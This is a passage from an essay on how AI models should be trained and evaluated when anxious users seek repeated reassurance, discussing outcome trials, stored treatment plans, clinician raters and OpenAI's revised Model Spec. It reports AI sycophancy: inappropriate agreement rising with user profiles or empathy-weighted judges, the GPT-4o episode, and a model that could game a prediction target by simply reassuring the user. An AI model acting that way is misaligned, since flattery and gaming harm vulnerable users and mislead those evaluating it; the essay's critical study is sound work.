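The immediate ratings hardly differed, but one assistant had led far more people to buy things they regretted. This is good evidence that later information can improve training when the outcome is clear, such as whether a television has the promised resolution. Anxiety is harder to simulate. If the simulation assumes that reassurance leads to avoidance, the assistant will learn to withhold reassurance whether or not the assumption is true.

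Developers could instead measure real outcomes by comparing whole versions of a model. OpenAI already tests new versions on small groups of users before release. It could follow volunteers for four weeks and ask what they had avoided as well as how they felt. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for a month. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed students using a wellbeing app for six weeks, and at the end they reported somewhat more positive emotion than a control group. A trial would need about 1,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many far more easily than a clinic could.

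#### Predictions, plans and repeated questions

An assistant could ask Ruth what she expects to happen in the shop and, after her visit, what did happen. This has some support from therapy, where patients whose expectations changed more after exposure tended to recover better. But therapists who asked for explicit predictions have not consistently got better results than those who did not, and none of the studies described here tested the practice in a general-purpose chatbot. If changes in Ruth's predictions were used as a training target, only those that follow a real visit should count, because a model could lower her prediction simply by telling her that she won't faint.

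An assistant can best handle the problem of consent by following a treatment plan that the user has described to it. Ruth could tell the assistant that she and her therapist have agreed on one answer per worry, and ask it to remind her of this when she asks again. Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill argue in *Psychiatry's Blind Spot* that patients make progress by practising coping skills themselves, and they call for guidance on how patients and clinicians can use chatbots without losing that practice. The closest evidence is from the small BT Steps trial, in which scheduled calls from a clinician greatly increased exposure homework. But a person made those calls, and language models given simulated exposure sessions often interrupted the exercise with calming advice.

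Storing the plan in the assistant's memory may not be enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Information about Ruth could help an assistant support her plan or make it more likely to go along with whatever she wants that evening.

Detecting repeated questions would address the reassurance cycle more directly than judging each reply separately. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude compulsively over dozens or hundreds of exchanges, even asking "should I shower or eat first". The pattern should be easy to spot within one long conversation, but finding it across several weeks requires the assistant to remember past conversations, which some users won't want. Repeating a question can be reasonable, for example if a symptom has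 become worse. There is little evidence on whether interrupting the cycle helps, beyond Pan's account of his own conversations.

#### Ratings from clinicians

Clinicians, rather than users, could rate replies, and might recognise when a soothing answer supports a compulsion. But they would still be predicting a reply's effect rather than observing it, and they may disagree, as the doctors in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study did. To judge a reply well, they would need to see the whole history and know what the user was trying to achieve.

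The instructions that raters receive matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose scoring rules emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rules that gave those values less emphasis. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, but a clinic that asked its raters only whether a reply was supportive could reproduce part of the problem it had hired them to solve.

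### What OpenAI's current policy asks for

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also adds guidance on how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

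These principles favour helping Ruth get to the supermarket, but they leave a difficult choice when she asks for reassurance at midnight. She wants to feel better then, but she intended to stop asking when she made the plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the spec solid but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

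A written policy also affects users only to the extent that training and testing put it into practice. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Both steps should help, but neither measures avoidance. After four weeks, Ruth could be very satisfied with an assistant that had made it comfortable for her to stay at home.
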